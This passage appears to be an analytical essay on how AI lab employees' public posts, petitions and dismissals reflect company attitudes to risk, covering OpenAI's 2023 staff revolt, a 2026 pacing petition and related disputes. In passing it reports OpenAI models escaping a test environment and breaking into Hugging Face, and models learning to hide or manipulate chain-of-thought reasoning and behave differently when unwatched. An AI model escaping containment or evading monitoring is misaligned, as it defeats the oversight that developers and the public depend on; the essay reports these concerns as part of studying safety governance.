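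A leader can restart the stalled group by posting too. If the employees' boss posts, that makes two posts, enough for both employees with threshold 2 to join. That brings the total to four, and the rest soon follow. An alarming event would have the same result if it lowered the second employee's threshold back to 1. Outsiders who saw ten posts could not tell whether the boss or the event was responsible.

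The model simplifies real offices, where people don't see every post and a friend's example may count for more than a stranger's. It also does not explain where thresholds come from.

### Hearts, a sentence and a letter

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. Brockman and senior researchers including Jakub Pachocki quit in protest, according to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries. The next night Altman posted "i love the openai team so much", and Brockman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, replied with hearts. SemiAnalysis called it "the night of a hundred hearts" and wrote that most employees had publicly supported Altman and Brockman.

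By Monday, employees were posting the same sentence: "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Murati was among those who posted it. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reports dozens of these posts, while Abrams and Williams (2023) report hundreds in *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*. Abrams and Williams compared the posts to the scene in the film *Spartacus* in which one captured slave after another claims to be the rebel leader.

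On the same day, employees threatened in an open letter to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. About 500 signed initially. By the afternoon, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023).

The hearts, the identical posts and the letter look very much like a cascade. Posting a heart carried little risk and might express only affection, whereas posting the sentence linked a named employee to a campaign, and signing the letter meant threatening to resign. Someone who would never have been among the first ten to threaten resignation could see a hundred hearts on Saturday and a stream of identical posts by Monday. Once about 90% had signed, not signing was probably the greater risk, because anyone who hadn't signed would stand out if Altman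 came back.

Reports of pressure support this reading. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* cites Business Insider's account that some employees felt pressured to sign the letter demanding that the board resign. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that staff also pressed Sutskever, a board member, to change sides over the weekend. He apologised on X and signed the letter. A former employee called the threat to leave for Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked".

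The posts are poor evidence that OpenAI's staff were accelerationists, although accelerationists celebrated the result. The sentence employees posted did not mention safety, speed or Altman. An employee could post it out of loyalty to colleagues, anger at the board's silence or concern for the share sale. Noam Brown wrote at the time that everyone at OpenAI was united. Staff had certainly acted together, but they need not have agreed about much. Emmett Shear, whom the board had just appointed interim chief executive, denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement on safety.

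### "Pacing the Frontier"

Lab employees published their petition, which is a few sentences long, on 28 July 2026. The signatories say AI could make the future dramatically better but might not. They report that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and they see "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist.

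The signers' one request is that Washington back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They do not ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying of the signers he had spoken to, "They don't want a pause." These signers want the option to pause, with a third party to support it.

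A launch-day copy of the petition's site lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names from the public. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, and Willison found 1,324 by 2 August. The later signatories included Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

Support differed greatly between companies. On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask counted each company's signatures on the site and divided them by its number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduced his figures.

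| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn headcounts are approximate. The Google figure may also be too high, because the headcount appears to cover only DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Sixty-two people at Meta had signed at launch. Nobody on the launch-day list gave xAI as their employer, and Mowshowitz called it the only lab "conspicuously missing". Perhaps nobody there agreed, nobody wanted to go first, or the organisers had few contacts at the company.

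About 4% of employees across the three companies had signed, compared with about 90% of OpenAI's staff in 2023. The rest had not necessarily refused. For example, the blogger who wrote *We Should Slow Down* supported the petition "categorically" but had been on vacation while it was circulating. Senior staff were much more likely to sign than employees overall. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

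Seventy signatories added public comments, which show that people with very different views signed the same short text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and compared AI that improves AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic wrote that building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them was "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected AI to turn out well but thought the chance of catastrophe was high enough to prepare for.

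Some signed despite serious doubts about pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that it could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan made in advance to one improvised in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a start-up that also trains AI models, feared that many proposals for a pause would give a few control of AI, and wanted time to invent a better mechanism.

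OpenAI's @viemccoy, who addressed part of a statement to "my accelerationist followers", went further than most in defending an accelerationist future, describing a galaxy where people lived alongside many artificial superintelligences. @viemccoy saw pacing as a way to reach that future without an accident. Roon also signed, as did Stephen McAleer, who had hinted in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to create superintelligence and had since moved to Anthropic.

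### Objections from both sides

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thought the signatories had been too timid. He said the opening sentence was like engineers announcing that a bridge "could help create dramatically better commutes" when they believe it may well collapse. He disliked the word "pace" and the suggestion that security measures and oversight could contain a self-improving machine. He would have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research ran out of control. Even so, he was glad the statement existed.

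Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording. He thought "stop" would have driven many signatories away, and that "pace" was a good choice for that reason. People need to see fewer colleagues sign a petition first when signing commits them to less. Weaker wording also makes each signature less informative, because signers have said that a brake would be useful to have, but not when anyone should use it.

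Opponents saw the beginnings of "international tyranny", or an attempt by the leading companies to protect their profits. These objections come mostly from Mowshowitz's dismissive summary, which may not present them fairly. A more substantial objection is that a slowdown in the United States could let China take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* added an economic objection, reporting that roughly 40% of the stock market now depended on expectations about AI. The signatories had asked for an international effort partly because of the concern about China, but they did not explain how to get China to agree or how to check that it had slowed down.

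Some people who favoured pacing thought the labs should not wait for the federal government. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted them to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on all the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately. Antitrust law could make such an agreement difficult. Stephanie Chan of Google listed it among the obstacles to coordination in her comment on the petition.

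One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that the petition would work. The reader pointed out that OpenAI's employees won in 2023 because they were pressuring their own management, which could not run the company without them. The federal government does not need their labour in the same way.

### Why did they sign?

Events may have changed employees' minds. A week before the petition appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Walker Smith of Meta cited the break-in as a warning sign, and @viemccoy wrote that recent events showed the need for more alignment work. Others described a change over a longer period. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said progress was much faster than he had expected even a year earlier, and Matthew Rahtz of Google said its pace shocked him after three years of testing models.

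The break-in probably encouraged people to sign the petition, but it is unlikely to have started it. Seven days would have been very little time for staff at several companies to agree on the wording and for the organisers to then collect more than 1,100 names. Anthropic had also already called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June.

Employees may instead have held these doubts for years and now found it safe to express them. Schulman wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Jeff Klingner of Google thought that coordination would become possible once people in America, China and the labs saw that the others also wanted to slow down. Neel Nanda, another Google researcher, was glad to find a consensus across the labs.

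The number of signatories grew by only 190, or about 17%, in the five days after publication. We would expect a larger increase if employees had been waiting to see how many others agreed. The organisers had gathered most of the support before the public could see the list, although colleagues may well have told one another that they were signing. Outsiders therefore saw little more than the end of a cascade in July 2026, whereas they could watch each step of the one in November 2023.

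Leaders' approval is the easiest explanation to support with evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed the petition, which the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. An employee of either company who signed was therefore asking for something the company already said it wanted. Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, had the highest proportion of employees who signed, while neither leaders nor staff at xAI visibly supported the petition.

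Hiring could produce the same pattern. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company with more emphasis on safety, and it has attracted people who worry about AI ever since. Its employees might have signed in greater numbers whatever Amodei did. The anonymous signatures only partly fit the explanation that approval made people bolder. About a third of Google's signatories at launch withheld their names, compared with under a fifth of OpenAI's, which is consistent with it. But about a quarter of Anthropic's also did, even though their chief executive's name was near the top of the list. Some people presumably withheld their names to avoid attention from strangers rather than from their managers.

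The most plausible explanation is that progress and accidents made more employees want a way to slow AI development, and their leaders' support made it easy to say so. Hidden doubts may have mattered more at Google or Meta than at Anthropic, where colleagues already discussed the danger openly. The organisers could test this explanation by publishing the signature times without names, which would show whether staff signed before or after their bosses.

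The cheerful posting continued after the petition, too. Days later, OpenAI researchers were excitedly predicting an "avalanche" of mathematical results. Employees had become more willing to say publicly that AI might be moving too fast, but they still enjoyed what it could do.

### Pachocki's essay

Pachocki, who had quit over Altman's dismissal in 2023, was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the petition's most senior signatories. On 6 September he explained his position at length in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on the company's website. He recalls a night in the middle of 2023 when he and a colleague stayed at the office after a project on reasoning models produced its first strong results. They thought less about products or benchmarks than about the "sobering fact" that they would see machines smarter than themselves. He had therefore been concerned for at least three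 years, although outsiders had heard much more about OpenAI's excitement.

He argues that AI is "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, and the result is too complicated for its makers to understand fully. They can reward a model for behaving well in training, but cannot be sure it will behave well in unfamiliar situations, especially if it believes nobody is watching.

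OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company tries not to reward or punish this text during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki warns that the method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

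He concludes from this that no lab has solved these problems well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wants governments to turn the labs' voluntary safety policies into mandatory limits that outside auditors or public agencies could enforce. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime.

Pachocki takes a stronger position than the petition, whose signatories had asked only for tools and stressed how hard it was for one company to slow down alone. He writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but does not say what would make this necessary.

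Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found part of Pachocki's argument circular. Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI, but he also wants development to slow down. These views are consistent if he means that OpenAI should keep up while others are racing, and that everyone should slow down together. Similarly, he considers automated AI research necessary for staying at the frontier but does not think the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate it. However, every lab can use this reasoning to justify continuing until the others stop.

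OpenAI was not obviously slowing down. On the day the essay appeared, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By its own measure, its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human researchers worked.

The essay still made it easier for other OpenAI employees to speak, because it is hard for a manager to call someone a doomer for repeating what the chief scientist has written on the company's website. Within days Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, published his own warning that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The timing is consistent with senior staff prompting one another to speak, but Ball had already signed the petition in July and may have needed no encouragement.

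People outside the labs were harder to persuade. Two days after the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants stricter rules for AI, objected that technology companies often call for one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, one of the measures Pachocki had just recommended. Pachocki may have been sincere, but chief scientists do not usually direct their companies' lobbying.

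## What employers permit and what they punish

OpenAI's leaders endorsed the pacing petition, so its employees could sign without defying anyone. Most staff posts have no such endorsement but stay up, and outsiders conclude that the employer tolerates them. That tolerance can mean several things.

A company encourages a post when its leaders reward it or help write it, as Altman did when he answered employees with heart emojis in November 2023. It permits a post when someone in authority knows about it and decides not to object. It ignores a post when nobody in authority has seen it or thinks it worth a conversation. Sometimes managers would like to punish the writer, but the law forbids it. Encouragement often leaves a public trace, such as a reply. Outsiders can't tell the other cases apart, because in each one the post stays up and its author keeps the job.

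### Written rules

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees, interns and contractors report breaches of the law or company policy, as well as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology might cause harm. They can report to a manager, the compliance team or an anonymous "Integrity Line". The company promises not to retaliate, including in subtle ways such as deliberately isolating someone.

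OpenAI's policy has no section on social media, but its examples of misconduct include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" and the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels". Employees may always report concerns to an outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, without telling OpenAI first. Journalists, independent safety groups and followers on X do not count as outside authorities. When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

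An employee who writes that a new OpenAI app is bad for people reveals no secret, and nothing in the policy forbids the post. It is less clear whether the policy protects it. According to the appendix for the European Union, the law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example when an earlier report led to no appropriate action or the danger to the public is imminent. The general terms, which apply in San Francisco, contain no equivalent provision.

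In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety precautions, Anthropic promised not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Google tells staff in its code of conduct to protect confidential information and consult its communications policies before disclosing anything externally, but also urges them to speak up if they see something wrong. Under Meta's code, only authorised people may speak for the company. The best public evidence of xAI's practice comes from two departures in 2025, described below.

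These documents mostly concern secrets and who may speak for the company. They leave a lot of room for opinions, jokes and predictions, which make up much of what lab employees post.

### The clauses OpenAI withdrew

Until May 2024, OpenAI also restricted what people could say after they left. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that the company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he doubted OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

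Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision that allowed it. Piper then published company documents that Altman had signed, which gave OpenAI that power. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but he was still responsible for them. Within days OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where the agreement bound both sides.

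Anthropic had a smaller problem of the same kind. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy three months later. Such clauses can bind people long after they leave. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy executive, to stop promoting her memoir about the company because of an agreement she had signed in 2017.

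The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that they approved of the company. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, did criticise OpenAI when she announced her departure, days after Leike's thread about "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). But both spoke in the same weeks as the row over the clauses, when enforcing one would have been especially embarrassing for OpenAI.

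### What the law protects

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The First Amendment does not stop a private company from firing someone over a post, because it restrains only the government. A post is legally protected only if a more specific law covers it.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. This right normally covers a joint post about pay or unsafe working conditions, but not a complaint that one engineer makes purely on his own behalf. The Act does not cover supervisors. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers could not offer covered employees severance agreements with sweeping non-disparagement clauses, though later boards can reverse such rulings.

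Employees who attack their company's product have weaker legal protection. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians in Charlotte, North Carolina, who had handed out leaflets during a contract dispute that attacked the quality of the station's programmes but didn't mention the dispute. By the same reasoning, a lab could fire employees for calling its app harmful to the public, unless they connected the complaint to their own working conditions. Employees could argue that a technology that might kill everybody is also a workplace hazard, but relying on a court to agree would be risky.

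California protects political activity more directly. Its Labor Code forbids employers to control employees' politics or influence them by threatening dismissal, and since 1979 the state's Supreme Court has interpreted political activity to include promoting a cause as well as supporting a candidate. A petition asking the U.S. government to support an international agreement has a strong claim to protection. Posting "Feel the AGI" probably doesn't, and including trade secrets in a political argument doesn't give an employee the right to publish them.

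SB 53, California's AI safety law, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. They may report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. SB 53 does not protect an employee who only posts the concern on X.

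Securities law can make employers stricter. Before a company sells shares to the public, American law limits publicity outside the official prospectus that might stir up demand. *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 listing, and Google had to add the text to its prospectus. A cheerful thread by a senior researcher could create a similar problem. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and OpenAI was preparing for an expected listing in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Staff who go quiet around a share sale may be following a lawyer's advice rather than becoming less optimistic.

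Employees can hold enough equity to make them careful. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had a combined stake of $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Once a company is listed, employees who know important secrets also risk accusations of insider trading when they sell shares.

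茄子 (2026), in *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票*, summarised a report that Anthropic might let ordinary employees sell shares only on schedules fixed in advance, so that it could keep sharing information freely inside the company. Anthropic had not yet decided in July. The schedules would not restrict what employees post, but they would weaken any temptation to talk up a model just before selling.

### Posts about Sora, subpoenas and Grok

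OpenAI released Sora, an app with a feed of AI-generated videos, on 30 September 2025. John Hallman, a researcher at the company, wrote on X that AI-based feeds were scary and that he had felt some concern when he learned of the release. He also praised the team that designed the app. His colleague Boaz Barak was worried and excited, and thought it was too early for OpenAI to congratulate itself on avoiding the problems of other social media. Altman responded to the general criticism by saying that the company needed money for computing power, and that it was nice to make people smile along the way. There is no public sign that OpenAI punished anyone.

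These posts tested OpenAI's tolerance only mildly, because the company had raised the same worries itself. *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* (O'Brien, 2025) reported those worries when Sora launched. Six months later, OpenAI said it would discontinue the app. Downloads had fallen by 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), so the decision isn't evidence that the critics had persuaded anyone.

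Joshua Achiam took a bigger risk ten days after the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a non-profit with three full-time employees, had accused OpenAI of intimidation, saying it had used its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to target critics while California was debating SB 53. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI had served Calvin with two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. OpenAI's Jason Kwon called them routine fact-finding in the Musk case.

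Achiam was then OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In a thread that Fortune (2025) described as written in a personal capacity, he wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career, and then said of the company's conduct, "this doesn't seem great." The Decoder noted that he also defended OpenAI's right to take part in debates about regulation. His fear for his career is informative because he knew the company well, but he faced no visible consequences. He was still there the following summer, as chief futurist, and signed the pacing petition.

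xAI was less relaxed. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, who worked there, posted his personal ranking of AI models for writing code. He placed Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released, below some of OpenAI's models. By his account, the company told him to delete the post or face dismissal because he had revealed confidential information by acknowledging that Grok 3 existed. He refused and resigned. Musk had been promoting Grok 3 on X since the previous July, so its existence was hardly a secret. xAI may have had a stricter rule for staff than for its owner, or it may have disliked the ranking.

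Michael Druggan, another xAI employee, left in July 2025 after posts welcoming the idea of AI succeeding humanity. When a user replied that he wanted his own child to live, Druggan called this selfish. Musk attributed the departure to "philosophical disagreements". That is plausible, because Musk had long said he fell out with Google co-founder Larry Page over whether it mattered if machines replaced people.

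### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It did not accuse them of posting anything improper, though all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026).

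Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

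Wang said OpenAI fired her for a different reason, opening an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had received access to the inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. They say she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story to The Information about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor, and say the story undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree to limits on such models.

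OpenAI replied that the "significant breach of trust" went beyond what the letter described and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*. The company told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its rules more than once. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors and preserving the ability to monitor models.

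Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, gave more detail in a letter sent to Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) states that OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. If the three discussed company business in those chats, OpenAI could argue that they had used an unapproved channel, whatever the messages contained. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

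Neither side has proved its case. The researchers gave specific explanations under their own names, but they have an interest in the outcome and may not know everything the investigators found. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to withhold details about former employees, but without those details nobody can check its accusation. The reason Wang reports supports the company's claim that the dismissals were about more than METR, but if her account of the email is complete, dismissal looks very harsh.

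OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* first reported that it had dismissed two researchers, and The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* named them as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said that his supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety, which he had shown to three outside researchers after removing sensitive material. He thought the real reason for his firing was a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied this.

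Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most of their colleagues do, because independent testing is part of the work, so they have more chances to break a confidentiality rule or misjudge what it covers. That could explain why OpenAI has dismissed some of them, but the violations could also be pretexts. It is hard to tell which when the company won't describe the violations.

The dismissals can discourage posting even though they weren't about posts. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI is "left guessing where the line is". An employee who is unsure may well decide a critical thread isn't worth the risk.

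| Case | Post or act | Employer's response | Employee's account | Employer's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin De Kraker, xAI, February 2025 | Ranked the unreleased Grok 3 below some rivals | Told him to delete the post or be dismissed, he says; he resigned | It was an opinion about a model Musk had already announced | He had revealed confidential information, as he reports its position |
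| Michael Druggan, xAI, July 2025 | Welcomed AI as humanity's successor | He left | He was stating a moral view | "Philosophical disagreements" |
| John Hallman and Boaz Barak, OpenAI, October 2025 | Voiced worries about Sora | Altman defended the app; no known punishment | They were worried but also impressed | The app would help pay for computing power |
| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI, October 2025 | Criticised the subpoenas | No known punishment | He was possibly risking his career | The subpoenas were routine |
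| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, October 2026 | Alleged mishandling of confidential information, not a post | Dismissal | Outside contacts were part of the job, and the email access was an IT failure | Repeated violations and a breach of trust |

### Opposing the president with money

OpenAI employees have also opposed their leaders outside X. At a staff meeting in May 2026, they questioned Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief, about the company's relationship with Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Greg Brockman had helped fund. OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the network on 1 June. Lovely, who reported on internal Slack messages about the dispute, concluded that employees had forced Brockman to back down.

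*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported in July that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Brockman's network. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it, and another $200,000 to a group that supported Alex Bores, the New York legislator, in a congressional primary. Bores narrowly lost, after Leading the Future had spent about $8.2 million against him.

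Such a donation is much better evidence of conviction than a profile tag, because few people would spend $200,000 on a joke. It is also public, since donors have to give their names and employers. Guardrails Alliance had taken in about $742,000 by the end of June, compared with nearly $76 million for the main opposing super PAC.

Sneha Revanur runs Encode, an organisation that OpenAI had subpoenaed. She took the donations as a sign that employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". She may be right, but California's protection of political activity would have made it risky for OpenAI to punish the donors, so its inaction is weak evidence of how its leaders felt. Altman made no public comment on the donations.

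Employees probably had more influence in the staff meeting and on Slack than they would have had on X. They were speaking to people who depended on their work, without embarrassing the company in public. Outsiders who study only public posts therefore miss much of the disagreement inside a lab, and may wrongly think its staff are united because they are polite on X.

### "They allow it, so they agree with it"

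When an OpenAI employee posts something alarming or boastful, people on X often argue that the company must agree because it lets the post stand. That follows only if the company knows about the post, could stop it without unacceptable consequences, and usually stops posts it disagrees with.

OpenAI probably knows about the posts that become famous. French-Owen thought somebody there would read any viral post about the company. It is much less safe to assume that an employer knows about posts by an engineer with 300 followers, or by a pseudonymous account whose owner it has not identified.

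Labs have less power to stop posts than they appear to. The law protects some posts, and punishing employees for others can hurt the lab. Rivals would hire a good researcher, colleagues may become anxious, and the punishment can attract far more attention than the post did. De Kraker's ranking, for example, would have had a small audience if xAI had ignored it.

The assumption that companies stop posts they disagree with is the weakest of the three. OpenAI left Achiam's thread alone while Kwon defended the subpoenas, and it can't have agreed with both men. Anthropic took no known action against Evan Hubinger when he wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Companies tolerate disagreement for many reasons, including a real belief in open debate.

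Some invented numbers show how little tolerance can tell an outsider. Suppose a lab leaves alone 99% of the posts it agrees with and 90% of those it disagrees with, and that a reader starts by thinking the two equally likely. After seeing that a post has stayed up, the reader should put the chance that the lab agrees at

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

This is barely more than the 50% the reader started with. If the lab punishes the writer instead, the chance that it disagrees is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. Punishment is much more informative because it is rare. Even then, the lab may object to a leaked fact but not to the opinion around it.

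### Critics and enthusiasts

The public cases do not show a pattern of labs punishing critics and protecting accelerationists. Hallman, Barak and Achiam criticised OpenAI and kept their jobs. Druggan, who left xAI, had gone further than most accelerationists by welcoming a future in which machines replace people. De Kraker was on neither side of the argument about how fast AI should be developed.

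Labs may still treat flattering disclosures more gently than unflattering ones. OpenAI's researchers have repeatedly hinted at impressive unreleased models, and no report suggests that the company disciplined them. Altman responded to the AGI rumours of January 2025 by telling the public to calm down. De Kraker revealed less than many of those hints did, and he lost his job after a post that made his employer's model look second-best. However, he worked for a different company, and OpenAI may have approved some of its researchers' hints in advance.

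If labs do enforce secrecy in this lopsided way, outsiders will see too much good news, even if no manager objects to criticism itself. An employee who wants to praise an unreleased model can hint, but one who has found a serious flaw in it may have to break a confidentiality rule to explain the problem. For example, the lawmakers' letter to Altman describes how two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was monitoring new models too loosely during tests. According to Constantin, the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. The public learned of the warnings only after the break-in.

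Five cases at two companies are too few to measure any bias, and they are not a representative sample. They became public because somebody resigned, lost a job or wrote something quotable. Companies may more often influence what employees say through informal warnings from managers, missed promotions or requests to delete posts, which usually stay private. The cases also provide no evidence about Google DeepMind or Meta, where staff may post freely or may have learned to avoid posting.

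## What outsiders can infer about a lab's attitude to risk

People often read a boastful or frightened post by a lab employee as evidence of how the lab treats danger. They seldom spell the argument out, but it needs four premises:

- The people who post mean what they write.
- They are typical of the company's staff.
- Staff views shape the company's decisions.
- Those decisions show the company's attitude to risk.

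The argument needs all four premises. A reader who is 80% sure that the posters are sincere, and 80% sure of each further premise if the ones before it hold, should be only about 41% sure of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). If the argument fails, the company may still be reckless, but the posts would not have shown it.

### Do they mean it?

The best evidence of sincerity comes from people who gave something up. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested and said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He did gain fame, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had a Wikipedia article within a day. But he could hardly have counted on that, because earlier resignation posts had attracted far less attention.

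Most posts require no sacrifice from their writers, and some writers have reasons to sound cheerful. In April 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the industry's job was to explain why AI was "going to be really good" for people and their families (Fortune, 2026). He was describing the company's message, not telling researchers what to post, but an employee who hears this from an executive can guess which posts will be welcome.

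*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces a thread in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible". If he is right, readers who discount optimism as salesmanship should also suspect that some calm statements hide alarm.

Sincere people may also be unable to publish everything they think. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. His complaint was about research papers, but the same problem affects posts, because readers see only the opinions that people feel free to share.

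### Who posts and who stays quiet

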